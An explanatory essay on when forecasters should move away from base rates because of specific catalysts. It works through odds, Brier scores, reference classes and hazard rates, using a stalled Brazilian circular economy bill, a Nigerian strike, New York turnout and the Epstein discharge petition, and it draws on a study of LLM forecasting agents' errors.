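# Base Rates and Catalysts in Forecasting: When a Historical Rate Should Give Way to a Specific Event

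## The problem, shown on one stalled bill

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among similar past cases, and most forecasters start from one. If a legislature has repeatedly put a bill on its agenda without voting on it, the base rate suggests that it won't vote next month either. But the forecast may need to change if there is a catalyst, a specific event that changes the incentives, powers or information of the people who decide the outcome. Examples include a summit, a legal deadline or a by-election that changes who holds the majority. Once such an event is in view, the process that produced the old rate may no longer be operating.

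Forecasters make two opposite mistakes here. Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than probability theory requires, often because the forecaster focuses too much on a vivid event. Base-rate anchoring means keeping a forecast near the base rate despite good evidence that the process that produced that rate has changed.

A Brazilian bill shows how the second error can look to the forecaster making it, and how hard it is to be sure afterwards that it was an error. The bill, PL 1.874/2022, would set up a National Circular Economy Policy, favouring repair, reuse and remanufacture over throwing things away. Brazil's Senate passed it on 19 March 2024, according to the Senate's own record of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 1874, de 2022 (Substitutivo da Câmara dos Deputados)* (Senado Federal, 2026). It then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, and stalled.

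Arguelles (2025), in a presentation for the industry confederation CNI, described the early steps. On 8 April 2024 the Chamber attached the bill to an older one so that deputies would handle them as a package. A month later the deputy Hugo Motta requested urgent treatment, which the Chamber granted on 12 November. By the autumn of 2025 Motta was the Chamber's president, which gave him a large say over what came to a vote. The package had a new lead bill by then, PL 3.899/2012, a thirteen-year-old proposal on sustainable production and consumption.

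Urgent status got the package onto the agenda but no further. FPA, the farm caucus, was advising its members to oppose the bill. Its *agenda da camara 05 de maio a 09 de maio* (2025) lists the package as item 16 and records that the session ended before deputies reached it. FPA's *resultado da agenda da camara 19 de maio a 23 de maio* (2025) shows the package at item 16 again two weeks later. This pattern continued into October.

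### Thirty per cent and seventy per cent

One forecasting question from October 2025 was whether the Chamber's plenary would approve the package containing PL 1.874/2022 between 15 October and 31 December. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) later gave the question to forecasting agents, which are language models that search for evidence and then give a probability. The agents could search only web pages archived around the time of the question, so they could not look up the result.

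An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 gave 30% on its first run and 35% on its second. A stronger system the same researchers built gave 70%. The Chamber approved the package on 29 October.

The researchers published the full trace of the first run. The agent made 17 web searches, nearly all using some combination of the bill numbers, "circular economy", "plenary", "vote" and a month. It opened the official tracking pages for both bills, and later reopened them, finding a string of sessions that had closed before the Chamber reached the package, including those of 7 and 8 October. It read a September article in which industry representatives called the text a "legislative monster", with more than 100 articles and fines of up to 4% of gross revenue. It also read that on 24 September the government, the opposition, and farming, industry and environmental groups had agreed to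 detach the Senate's bill from the package and put it to a separate vote.

None of the agent's 17 queries mentioned the climate or COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was to host in Belém from 10 November, and the word "COP30" doesn't appear in its reasoning either. In its final answer, the agent weighed four points in favour: the bill's urgent status, a finance minister who called it a priority, the September agreement, and the tendency of legislatures to clear more bills at the end of the year. It judged that these were outweighed by the unfinished detachment, the industry complaints and, above all, the package's failure to reach a vote every time the Chamber scheduled it.

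Some of this reasoning was weak even without the summit. The agent treated the unfinished detachment as an obstacle, but the question's rules accepted approval either as part of the old package or as a separate bill. Liptay and colleagues add that the agent relied heavily on industry complaints of 11 September, although it had read about the agreement, thirteen days later, that was meant to settle them. The agent also noted signs of movement on the tracking page but inferred little from them. The rapporteur, the deputy in charge of the text, had filed three draft opinions in under three weeks, the sixth on 26 September, the seventh on 8 October and the eighth on 15 October.

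In the second run, a broader query happened to turn up the summit, which the first run had missed. The agent still gave only 35%, discounting the summit in favour of the bill's procedural history. Better searching would not have fixed that forecast, because the agent already had the relevant fact and gave it too little weight.

The stronger system's output described the summit as "an exceptionally strong political catalyst". A government about to host the world's climate negotiators wants environmental achievements to show them, and a bill that had been one of many could now become one of those achievements if it passed in time. Brazil's environmental caucus had given the Chamber's presidency a written list of bills to pass as a legacy for COP30, including the circular economy bill. FutureSearch, the company where the researchers work, describes the weaker agent's mistake as failing to ask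 "why now?"

### Rates, odds and scores

Every base rate comes from a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster counts, and this bill belonged to several. None of the 2025 sessions that had the package on the agenda approved it, which gives a rate of zero. Of all the questions in the researchers' set, 27.3% resolved yes (385 yes and 1,027 no, by FutureSearch's count). The rate was presumably higher for Brazilian bills with urgent status in the last weeks of a parliamentary year. The agent mentioned the year-end effect but never tried to estimate that rate.

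The rate was zero because each session had ended before the deputies reached the package, not because they had voted it down. The record therefore mostly reflected the package's place on the agenda, and the Chamber's leaders could move it up whenever they had a reason to. Repeated defeats on the floor would have been much stronger evidence against approval than repeated failures to reach item 16.

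An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, and an inside view is one based on the particulars of the case at hand. The agent's 30% was mainly an outside view, though an oddly narrow one, since its reference class was a single bill's own past. The 70% gave much more weight to the inside view, in this case who was hosting what and when. Like most real forecasts, both combined the two views, but they differed in how far the particulars could move the estimate.

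To measure that pull it helps to turn probabilities into odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A forecast of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A forecast of 70% is odds of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

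The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the outcome will occur than if it will not. Raising a forecast from 30% to 70% means raising the odds from 0.43 to 2.33, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 5.4.

The definition makes more sense applied to a whole class of bills than to a single summit, because COP30 was going to open in Belém whether or not the Chamber voted. Take 100 stalled bills, of which 30 eventually passed and 70 failed (the numbers are invented). Suppose that 21 of the successes and 9 of the failures had a summit or similar event ahead of them. That is 70% of the successes and about 13% of the failures, a ratio of 5.4. Of the 30 bills with such an event ahead of them, 21 passed, or 70%. A forecaster who moves from 30% to 70% because of the summit alone believes that the real figures are roughly like these.

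Nobody has measured them. The 5.4 measures the difference between two forecasts, not the strength of COP30 as evidence. The agent's 30% was not a bare base rate, since it already allowed for the September agreement and the finance minister's support, and the two systems differed in more than their view of the summit. The agent's own two runs, 30% without the summit and 35% with it, imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, and even that may be noise. When the researchers ran this agent eight times on each of a set of hard questions, its answers to a question typically had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

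Forecasters commonly grade these predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. The Chamber approved the package, so the agent's first forecast gets (0.30 − 1)², or 0.49, and the stronger system's forecast gets (0.70 − 1)², or 0.09.

| Forecast | Odds | Score if the Chamber approves | Score if it does not |
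|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (agent, first run) | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 35% (agent, second run) | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 70% (stronger system) | 2.33 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Someone who answered 27.3% to every question in the set would average about 0.20, so 0.49 is a bad score. But one bill's score can't show which forecaster judged the situation better. If the bill had stayed stalled through October and November, the two scores would have been swapped. If 30% of bills in this position pass, then 30% is the correct forecast, and it will still score 0.49 on every bill that passes. Someone who always says 30% will score better on average than someone who always says 70%, as long as fewer than half of such bills pass.

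### Was it the summit?

The first of two reasons to be careful with this case is that the bill is in the study because the agent forecast it badly. The researchers took 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, asked expert human forecasters to look for serious errors of judgment, and kept the cases where a second run made the same error. This method finds catalysts that the agent wrongly ignored, but it misses the summits and deadlines that the agent rightly ignored, because those forecasts scored well and never reached the reviewers. Estimating how often an event like COP30 deserves this much weight would require both groups.

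The 70% forecast benefits from the same selection. About half of the search was for questions on which the stronger system, which made that forecast, had beaten the agent by the widest margins, so its forecasts on questions found that way were bound to look good. Hindsight played no part in the 70% forecast, because the system made it without knowing the outcome.

The second reason is that the bill's supporters and its main opponents had reached a deal by late September, one broad enough that it might have carried the bill through before the end of the year even without a summit. The official summary of the sitting of 29 October, Câmara dos Deputados' *Sumário da Sessão nº 236.2025* (2025), gives this reading considerable support. José Guimarães, the government's leader in the Chamber, defended the text as the product of wide negotiation with the opposition and warned that any change at that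 point would put the deal at risk. Rodrigo Rollemberg, of the Brazilian Socialist Party, complained that recent changes had relieved agribusiness of its obligations. If he was right, the farm caucus had lost much of its reason to fight a bill it had opposed in May, which would have helped the bill whenever it came to a vote.

The Chamber approved a rewritten version of the old package, although the agreement announced in September had been to detach the Senate's bill and vote on it alone. Guimarães spent part of the sitting arguing against a motion to go back to the Senate's text, and another deputy, Bibo Nunes, protested that the rapporteur had produced three different reports in a single day. Parties still haggling over terms on the day of a vote usually have a deadline, and the obvious candidate here is the summit, which was twelve days away.

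The debate contains little direct evidence that COP30 was the catalyst. One deputy, Maria do Rosário, spoke of the importance of acting on the eve of COP30, but she was talking about a different bill, on the silting of rivers, which the Chamber took up at the same sitting. Having two environmental measures on one agenda so close to the summit may hint that the leadership had it in mind. The case for COP30 as the catalyst therefore rests on the timing, a written request from sympathetic legislators and the presence of another environmental bill on the agenda. This evidence makes it likely that the summit helped, but doesn't establish that the bill would have stalled again without it.

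The two explanations may be compatible. An approaching summit can bring opposed parties to an agreement, and if that happened here, COP30 helped the bill by prompting the agreement. A forecaster who raised the probability once for COP30 and again for the agreement would then have counted part of the same effect twice.

The question was only about passage in the Chamber. Because the Chamber had changed the text, the bill had to go back to the Senate, whose president sent it to three committees on 8 May 2026, six months after the summit. Senado Federal's *Criação da Política Nacional de Economia Circular é aprovada na CCJ* (2026) reports that the first of them, the justice committee, approved the bill on 2 December 2026 after restoring nearly all of the Senate's original wording, with the Chamber's additions to follow as a separate bill. The economic affairs committee must consider it next,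 so more than a year after COP30, Brazil still has no circular economy law. A forecaster asked in October 2025 whether Brazil would have one in time for the summit should have given a probability close to zero, because the host's wish for something to show could speed up a vote in one house much more easily than it could get two houses to agree on a text in under a month.

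## Setting the historical rate

A forecaster has to define the exact outcome before counting anything. For example, whether Brazil's Chamber of Deputies would pass the circular economy bill is a different question from whether Brazil would have a circular economy law, and the two need different base rates. The forecaster then lists the reference classes the case could belong to, counts how often the outcome occurred in each, converts those rates to the question's time period, and compares the results.

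### What counts as passing

The historical rate for bills in the US Congress depends on whether the question is about passing the House of Representatives or becoming law. In 2015–16 the House passed 896 bills against 6,634 introduced, or 13.5%, according to Brookings' *Vital Statistics* (2017). The figure for 2013–14 was 11.3%. Enactment is much rarer, since the Senate has to agree and the president usually has to sign. The legislation-tracking site POPVOX (2011) put the share of bills enacted at about 5% since 1999, and the fact-checking site Gigafact later gave 3.6% for the previous ten Congresses. Someone who used the House's rate to forecast enactment would start roughly two to four times too high.

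Even the enactment figures measure different things. POPVOX left out resolutions, most of which never become law. Rogers (2025), for the tracking service BillTrack50, counted 274 successes against 11,815 bills introduced in 2025, or 2.3%, and a large share of the successes were ceremonial items such as commendations. The 2.3% also isn't comparable with a rate for whole Congresses, because bills introduced in 2025, the first year of a two-year Congress, could still pass in 2026.

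Raw counts can also be too low. An article in Washington Monthly gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health care law, which absorbed several ideas that had been separate bills. The statistics count those bills as dead in committee, although their contents became law. The Brazilian bill could likewise pass as part of its package, so a forecaster who counted only bills that passed under their own numbers would have started with too low a rate.

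The rate also depends heavily on how far a bill has got. Quorum (2016), a company that sells software for tracking legislation, counted 782 bills that the House considered on the floor in the 2015–16 Congress, of which it passed 773, or 98.8%. The historical averages it gives, 626 passed out of 649 considered, work out at 96.5%. Nearly all the failures therefore happen earlier, presumably because leaders seldom bring up a bill they expect to lose. (Quorum's 773 and Brookings' 896 describe the same Congress, which is a good reason to take both halves of a fraction from one source.)

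A forecaster should be careful about applying the 98.8%, because it covers only bills that came up, and the Brazilian package had spent months on the agenda without coming up. A bill that has left committee but has no date for a vote presumably has a chance between 13.5% and 98.8%, a range too wide to be useful until someone counts bills in that position. Sunlight Foundation's *How 60,000 bills tried to become law* (2014) raises a similar objection to any single success rate, since Congress fast-tracks some bills, sends others back and forth between its two houses, and passes a few that are then vetoed. The article instead charts how often bills moved from each status to every other, so a forecaster can start from the stage a bill has reached.

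### The reference class problem

In 1876 the logician John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to both the class of Englishmen aged fifty and the class of people with consumption. The two classes have different survival rates, and nothing about Smith determines which rate to use. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named this the problem of the reference class, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

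A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer cases, so its rate is less certain. If 12 of 40 similar bills passed, the rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the forecaster keeps only the eight most similar bills, the standard error at the same rate is about 16 points. The narrower class is worth using only if its true rate differs from the broad one by enough to outweigh the extra noise.

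Narrowing a reference class doesn't always improve a forecast. According to a reader's letter in The Washington Times, a weak source but one based on figures from the tracking site GovTrack, the success rate for bills over 26 Congresses was 5.8%. The rate hardly differed in the eight Congresses when one party held the presidency and both houses, because members introduced more bills as well as enacting more. If that tally is right, a forecaster estimating the share of bills that pass can ignore party control and keep the larger class.

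Reichenbach's rule also fails to pick out one class when the candidates overlap. Urgent bills and environmental bills are both reasonable classes for the Brazilian case, and neither contains the other. Urgent environmental bills are a narrower class than either, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate.

Critics often treat the reference class problem as fatal to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that versions of the other main accounts of probability face it as well. Subjectivism, for example, treats a probability as a degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, a forecaster doesn't need to choose a class but has no reason to prefer 40% to 4%. If beliefs should also match observed frequencies, the forecaster must still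 decide which frequencies to use.

Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. A bill then has one probability of passing given that it is urgent and another given that it is environmental, and the two don't conflict. He concedes that this leaves open which probability a person should act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a single-case probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which objective facts ought to constrain it.

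*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem across a large set of predictions, though they can't solve it for any one of them. A forecaster with hundreds of scored questions can at least check which kinds of class have tended to give good rates. Someone facing a single question usually has to settle for averaging the rates from several defensible classes. Those rates must all cover the same length of time.

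### From a rate to a time window

The hazard is the chance that an event occurs in the next unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazard is h in every period, the chance of getting through one period without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n periods is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that the event happens at some point in the window is therefore:

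1 − (1 − h)^n

In reverse, the same formula converts a probability p over n periods into a hazard of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n) in each. The House's 13.5% over a two-year Congress is about 0.6% a month, or 1.5% over an eleven-week window like the one in the Brazilian question. That would be a poor forecast for a bill already on the agenda, because the class consists mostly of bills that never got near a vote, and because the calculation assumes that the House is equally likely to pass a bill at any time during the two years.

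Often the most relevant record is short and contains no successes. Suppose, in an invented case, that a bill has been on the agenda for eight sittings without a vote and that ten more sittings remain before the question closes. The raw rate is zero out of eight, but a forecast of zero would mean that no number of further sittings could produce a vote, and eight sittings can't establish that. Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero by estimating the chance of success on the next trial as:

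(s + 1)/(n + 2)

where s is the number of successes in n trials. For the bill this gives 1/10, or 10% for the next sitting.

The 10% is an estimate from only eight sittings, and each further sitting without a vote is evidence that the true hazard is lower. Laplace's rule gives 1/10 for the first of the ten remaining sittings, 1/11 for the second if the first passes without a vote, and so on down to 1/19 for the tenth. The chance of no vote in all ten is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × … × 18/19, which cancels to 9/19, so the chance of a vote is 10/19, or 53%. If the forecaster instead treats 10% as the known hazard, the chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

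| Further sittings | Chance of a vote, hazard known to be 10% | Chance of a vote, hazard uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% |
| 20 | 88% | 69% |

The two methods give the same estimate for the next sitting, but their estimates diverge for later ones. Some bills with a record like this have almost no chance at any sitting, and extra sittings barely help them. The first method doesn't account for those bills, so it overstates how much extra time helps.

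Laplace's rule assumes at the start that every hazard between 0 and 100% is equally likely, which amounts to a 50% chance of a vote at the first sitting. That is far too high for most stalled bills. Suppose that similar bills typically have a 5% chance of a vote at their first sitting on the agenda. The forecaster can count that as one success in 20 earlier trials, which makes the estimate for the next sitting 1/28, or 3.6%. Carrying the uncertainty forward as before gives a 27% chance of a vote over ten sittings, instead of 53%. With only eight observations, the starting assumption matters about as much as the data, and the forecaster has to choose a reference class to set it.

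All of these calculations also treat the sittings as independent trials, which they are not, because the same leaders set the agenda each time, with the same allies to satisfy and the same objections to face. If the package was item 16 every time for the same reason, the eight sittings are closer to one observation than to eight. The remaining ten sittings are not independent either. In the extreme case, a single leadership decision settles whether any of them will hold a vote, and the chance of a vote over ten sittings is no higher than the chance at one. If that chance is 10% at each sitting, the chance over all ten is 65% with complete independence and 10% with complete dependence, and a real legislature falls somewhere in between.

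### Comparing the results

Suppose the forecaster in the invented case finds two more reference classes. In the last ten sittings of earlier years, the legislature approved 12 of 40 urgent bills, or 30%. Of 20 finance ministry priority bills that had reached the same stage, it approved 9 within ten sittings, or 45%. The average of these two rates and the 53% from the bill's own record is about 43%. This assumes that a bill that reaches a vote in this legislature almost always passes, so the three rates describe nearly the same outcome.

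Under the Brier score, the average of several forecasts scores at least as well as the separate forecasts do on average, whatever the outcome. If the bill passes, the three rates have a mean score of 0.338, and their average scores 0.329. If it fails, the figures are 0.191 and 0.182. The gain is about 0.009 in both cases because it equals the variance of the three rates. This is a modest improvement over choosing one of the classes at random. A forecaster who could tell which class was best would do better to use that one alone.

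So averaging makes sense when the forecaster has no good reason to prefer one class over another, but it doesn't justify including a class that clearly no longer fits the case. Including the 1.5% rate for all introduced bills would lower the average from 43% to 32%, even though the bill in question has already passed the stage where most of those bills died. The spread from 30% to 53% also suggests that no reasonable choice of class would change the forecast drastically. If the rates had ranged from 5% to 80%, the classes would differ in some important way, and identifying that difference would be more useful than taking the mean.

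### Catalysts the rate already contains

Past bills had deadlines, summits and elections too. If some of the bills in a class passed because of such events, the class's rate already includes part of the events' effect. A forecaster who then adjusts fully for the event in the current case counts that part twice.

| | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline within the window | 20 | 20 | 50% |
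| No deadline | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| All bills | 26 | 74 | 26% |

The right forecast for a bill with a deadline is 50%. Bills without a deadline pass 10% of the time, and the odds of passing are nine times as high with a deadline (1.00 against 0.11). That factor of nine applies only to the 10% rate, because it compares bills with a deadline to bills without one. The overall rate of 26% already includes bills with deadlines, so multiplying its odds of 0.35 by nine gives a forecast that is too high (odds of about 3.2, or 76%).

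A forecaster who starts from 26% needs the likelihood ratio for the whole class. A deadline was present for 20 of the 26 bills that passed (77%) and 20 of the 74 that failed (27%), a ratio of 2.85. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.35 by 2.85 gives odds of 1, which is again a probability of 50%.

The more common the event was in past cases, the less a forecaster should add for it. If 90 of the 100 bills had faced a deadline, with the same success rates in each group, the overall rate would have been 46%, and learning of a deadline would raise the forecast by only four points. If all 100 had faced one, the forecaster should add nothing.

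Forecasters rarely have a table like this, but they can usually find out what conditions the cases in a class faced. In the Brazilian example, the weaker agent counted the year-end rush in the bill's favour. That was reasonable for a forecaster starting from the package's own record between May and October, which included no year-end. A rate based on urgent Brazilian bills in the closing weeks of earlier years would already have included the year-end effect. The forecaster would still have needed to adjust for the summit, because few of those bills can have faced anything like it.

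### Does using comparison classes help?

The strongest experimental evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, the team's volunteers gave probabilities on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned some of them to a training course of less than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to look for base rates and comparison classes (another name for reference classes). *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control group. Mellers and colleagues (2014), covering the first two years, found gains in calibration (whether things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and resolution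 (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't).

The trial is good evidence for the course but weaker evidence for comparison classes, which were only one of its lessons. In the first year the team also tried a different course, which taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. It improved scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the course with base rates. The analysis covers only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the groups may have been less alike than random assignment had made them. Part of the first-year benefit also appears to have come from trained forecasters returning to each question more often.

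In the fourth year, the trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used in a forecast, and forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked tended to score better. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call this evidence "far from decisive" because people's later reports of how they reasoned are unreliable, so they looked at what forecasters had written. One forecaster, asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a written rationale used a comparison class, as the second forecaster's did, and averaged the results for each forecaster.

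Forecasters with higher averages were more accurate. The correlation between comparison-class use and accuracy was 0.18 among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament (about 3% of the variation in accuracy) and 0.32 across 1,948 forecaster-years from the Good Judgment Project (about 10%). In the project's fourth year, the classifier's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.33, compared with 0.15 for the ticked boxes, which suggests that the boxes were a poor measure. But people who write about comparison classes also write more and differ in other ways, and the larger sample included teams of "superforecasters" whom the project had picked for their past accuracy, so these correlations can't show whether using comparison classes itself improves accuracy.

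*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same tournament, so its evidence is only partly independent. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, to score 55,463 rationales for 60 patterns of reasoning. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of them and statistical reasoning, which includes the use of base rates, in only 19%. The 2022 classifier still predicted which forecasters were accurate, with a correlation of 0.28, but its correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts was at most 0.03. Some of that drop is unavoidable because single outcomes are noisy. Still, a base rate in a single rationale is a poor reason to trust that forecast.

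When the researchers fitted a model to all the patterns together, reliance on the inside view predicted lower accuracy, while statistical reasoning added almost nothing to the prediction. Forecasters who count past cases may also be the ones who pay attention to how much time is left and give probabilities that match their arguments. Both of those patterns had large weights in the model, so counting would add little beyond them. The results are also averages over questions of every kind, and a habit that helps on most questions can still hurt on the few where the underlying process has changed. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues accept that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude reference class that groups dissimilar cases.

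In the 2026 analysis, forecasters who stated a baseline and then raised it, for some reason other than the passage of time, were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.15. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work had linked upward adjustments to optimism and overreaction. The association nearly disappeared in a regression that included the other patterns, so the advantage may come mostly from having a baseline in the first place.

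## Testing whether an event changes the process behind the rate

After finding a base rate, a forecaster should check whether any upcoming event will change the process that produced it. Finding such an event depends first on what the forecaster searches for. Searches for a bill's number or a strike's start date mostly return procedural news, which only adds detail about the old process. The agent in the Brazilian case missed the summit on its first run because it searched this way. Before reading more about procedure, a forecaster should ask who decides the outcome, why they would act now, and what is on their calendar before the question closes.

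Liptay and colleagues describe a Nigerian case in which these questions would have helped. Their agents forecast whether ASUU, the Nigerian university lecturers' union, would start a nationwide strike of at least a week between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union was already holding a two-week warning strike, which had begun two days too early to count. Its president, Chris Piwuna, said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 relied on that threat and on the union's history of following warning strikes with indefinite ones. It gave a probability of 72% on its first run and 75% on its second, but no new strike took place.

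The union's National Executive Council would make the decision. Piwuna had said at the same press conference that the union would meet after the two weeks to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. The agent read this but left it out of its final reasoning. The council had little reason to act at once, since the union was reporting progress on five of its seven demands. It also had reason to wait, because Nigeria's labour federation had given the government four weeks to settle and universities close for Christmas. The researchers' stronger system took these facts into account and produced a probability of 30%. The council suspended the warning strike on 22 October, and the union signed an agreement with the government on 23 December.

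The evidence that better forecasters pay more attention to decision-makers is weak. A language model ranked the themes in each system's written rationales. The motives of powerful people were among the top three themes in 43% of the stronger system's rationales, against 34% of the Opus agent's. But institutional rules and procedure also made the top three more often (63% against 51%), so the stronger system's advantage didn't come from ignoring procedure. Its rationales also followed a fixed structure, which may explain part of both differences.

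### What produced the old rate?

To tell whether an event disrupts a process, a forecaster has to know what the process was. Another of the researchers' October 2025 questions was whether New York City's mayoral election would draw at least 1.3 million ballots. No mayoral general election had reached that total since 2001, and the Opus agent, working later from archived web pages, gave it a 25% chance. Turnout was 2.2 million, according to FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, a blog post about forecasts that relied too much on historical patterns.

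New York elects a mayor every four years, so the 24-year record included only five elections after 2001. Counting 2001 as a success and the next five as failures, Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%. The agent may not have done this calculation, but its forecast was no higher than that, so it effectively gave no weight to anything different about 2025.

FutureSearch attributes the low turnout of those years to uncompetitive races. New York is heavily Democratic, so the Democratic primary often decides who becomes mayor, and only registered party members can vote in it. FutureSearch estimates that this excluded about 1.4 million voters from the primary. They could vote in November, but the race was usually all but decided by then. In 2025 an independent candidate was campaigning for these voters, which gave them a reason to turn out. If turnout had been low because few New Yorkers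 were registered, a close race would have made much less difference.

The agent could also have measured interest directly from turnout in the 2025 primary, which had already matched that of recent general elections. Primary turnout was still short of 1.3 million, but it came from a smaller pool of eligible voters, and it showed that interest was unusually high even without a theory of why.

### Does the event change payoffs, remove a veto or only attract attention?

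An event can affect a decision in two ways. It can change what the decision-makers gain or lose by acting, as COP30 did for Brazil's government, or it can remove someone's power to stop them. Many events do neither and only bring more coverage. Piwuna's threat of a total strike made headlines, but the union's council could drop it and lose little.

The discharge petition in the US House of Representatives is an unusually clear example of an event that removes a veto. The Speaker and the other leaders of the majority party normally control which bills reach the floor, but if 218 members, a majority of the full House, sign a petition, they can force a vote over the leaders' objections. Axios' *Congress rebuilds this rare "Hail Mary" tactic into a major new weapon* (2025) reports that members had filed 676 petitions since 1935, of which 44 reached 218 signatures (6.5%) and seven led to laws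 (1%), but Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* quotes a 2023 post on the House's website that put the share reaching 218 below 4%.

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, filed petition No. 9 on 2 September 2025, according to the Clerk of the House. He wanted to make the Justice Department release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The last signature he needed was from Adelita Grijalva, a Democrat who had won a special election in Arizona in September and had promised to sign. Cappelletti, Brown and Kinnard (2025), in *Rep. Grijalva signs petition on Epstein files*, report that the Speaker, Mike Johnson, refused to seat her while the House was out of session, as it had been since mid-September. The House returned on 12 November to vote on a government funding deal. Johnson swore her in that day, more than seven weeks after her election,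 and she signed.

The 6.5% rate would therefore have helped little in October. The petition needed one more signature, and the missing member had publicly committed to signing, so the main uncertainty was when the House would next meet. A forecaster checking the Speaker's calendar would have started following the negotiations to reopen the government, which were otherwise unrelated to Epstein.

After 12 November, the relevant rate was 16%, the share of petitions with 218 signatures that ended in a law (7 of 44). Jacobson (2025) wrote the next day in *The Epstein files, Trump and Congress* that there was "still a long road ahead", a reasonable view given that record. But the House passed the bill by 427 votes to 1 on 18 November (Groves, 2025, *House votes 427-1 to release Epstein files in remarkable rebuke to Trump*). The Senate agreed to it within hours without a recorded vote (JURIST, *Trump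 signs Epstein Files Transparency Act into law*), and President Trump signed it on 19 November.

Only 218 members had signed the petition to force a vote, so at least 209 of those who voted for the bill had not signed it. Once Johnson could no longer keep the bill off the floor, members had to vote publicly on releasing the files, and almost nobody wanted to be seen protecting them. Trump had also dropped his opposition two days before the vote, presumably because he expected to lose. We therefore can't know how many Republicans would have defied him, but his reversal also followed from the Speaker's loss of control.

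Most petitions that reach 218 signatures still don't produce a law, because the Senate or the president can block the bill. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) counted eight petitions that had reached the threshold in the current Congress by May 2026. Only the Epstein bill had become law, while several others had passed the House and stalled in the Senate. One of the bills would restore collective bargaining rights that Trump had taken from most federal employees. The Spokesman-Review expected him to veto it if the Senate ever passed it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A forecaster should list everyone whose consent the outcome needs, cross off those who can no longer block it after the event, and ask why each of the others would agree.

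The rate at which petitions reach 218 signatures has changed. Figures compiled by Don Wolfensberger and posted by Claremont McKenna College show that 2 of 20 petitions (10%) became eligible for a vote in 2023–24, and 4 of 13 (31%) in 2025. Massie told NOTUS that the reason was the House's tiny majority. In December 2025 there were 213 Democrats, so a petition they all signed needed only five Republicans. The small majority can't be the whole explanation, since it was almost as small in 2023–24. But it is a good reason not to apply a rate dating back to 1935, which comes mostly from Houses where the minority would have needed far more defectors.

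### Does the effect fall inside the window?

A catalyst matters to a forecast only if it takes effect before the question closes, and it may undo a trend that the forecaster has extrapolated. One question in the same set was whether Argentina's peso would lose at least 8% of its value at the official exchange rate between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The peso had already moved 6.5% in five days, and the Opus agent gave a probability of 85%. Its rationale mentioned, in one bullet point, that a midterm election was six days away and that the incumbent was leading. FutureSearch reports that the election went as predicted, the peso rose roughly 10% the next day, and by the end of the year it had lost about 5%.

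Only six of the 72 days left in the window came before the election. If fear of the result was driving the peso down, as FutureSearch believes, that fear would either prove justified or disappear within a week. The peso's value in late December would then depend mainly on who had won, so the forecaster could infer very little about the two months after the vote from five days of pre-election selling.

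FutureSearch goes further and treats the rally as foreseeable, because the incumbent was ahead in the polls and a good result for an incumbent usually strengthens an emerging-market currency. But traders could read the same polls, and if they had been sure of the result, they would have bought pesos before the election, leaving little room for a 10% jump afterwards.

The 85% was too high even for someone unsure about the election. Suppose the forecaster gave the incumbent a 60% chance of a good result and thought an 8% loss was certain after a bad one. A forecast of 85% would then imply a 75% chance of an 8% loss even after a good result (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85). Splitting the forecast by election result would have exposed that assumption, which is hard to defend.

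### Can the procedure finish in time?

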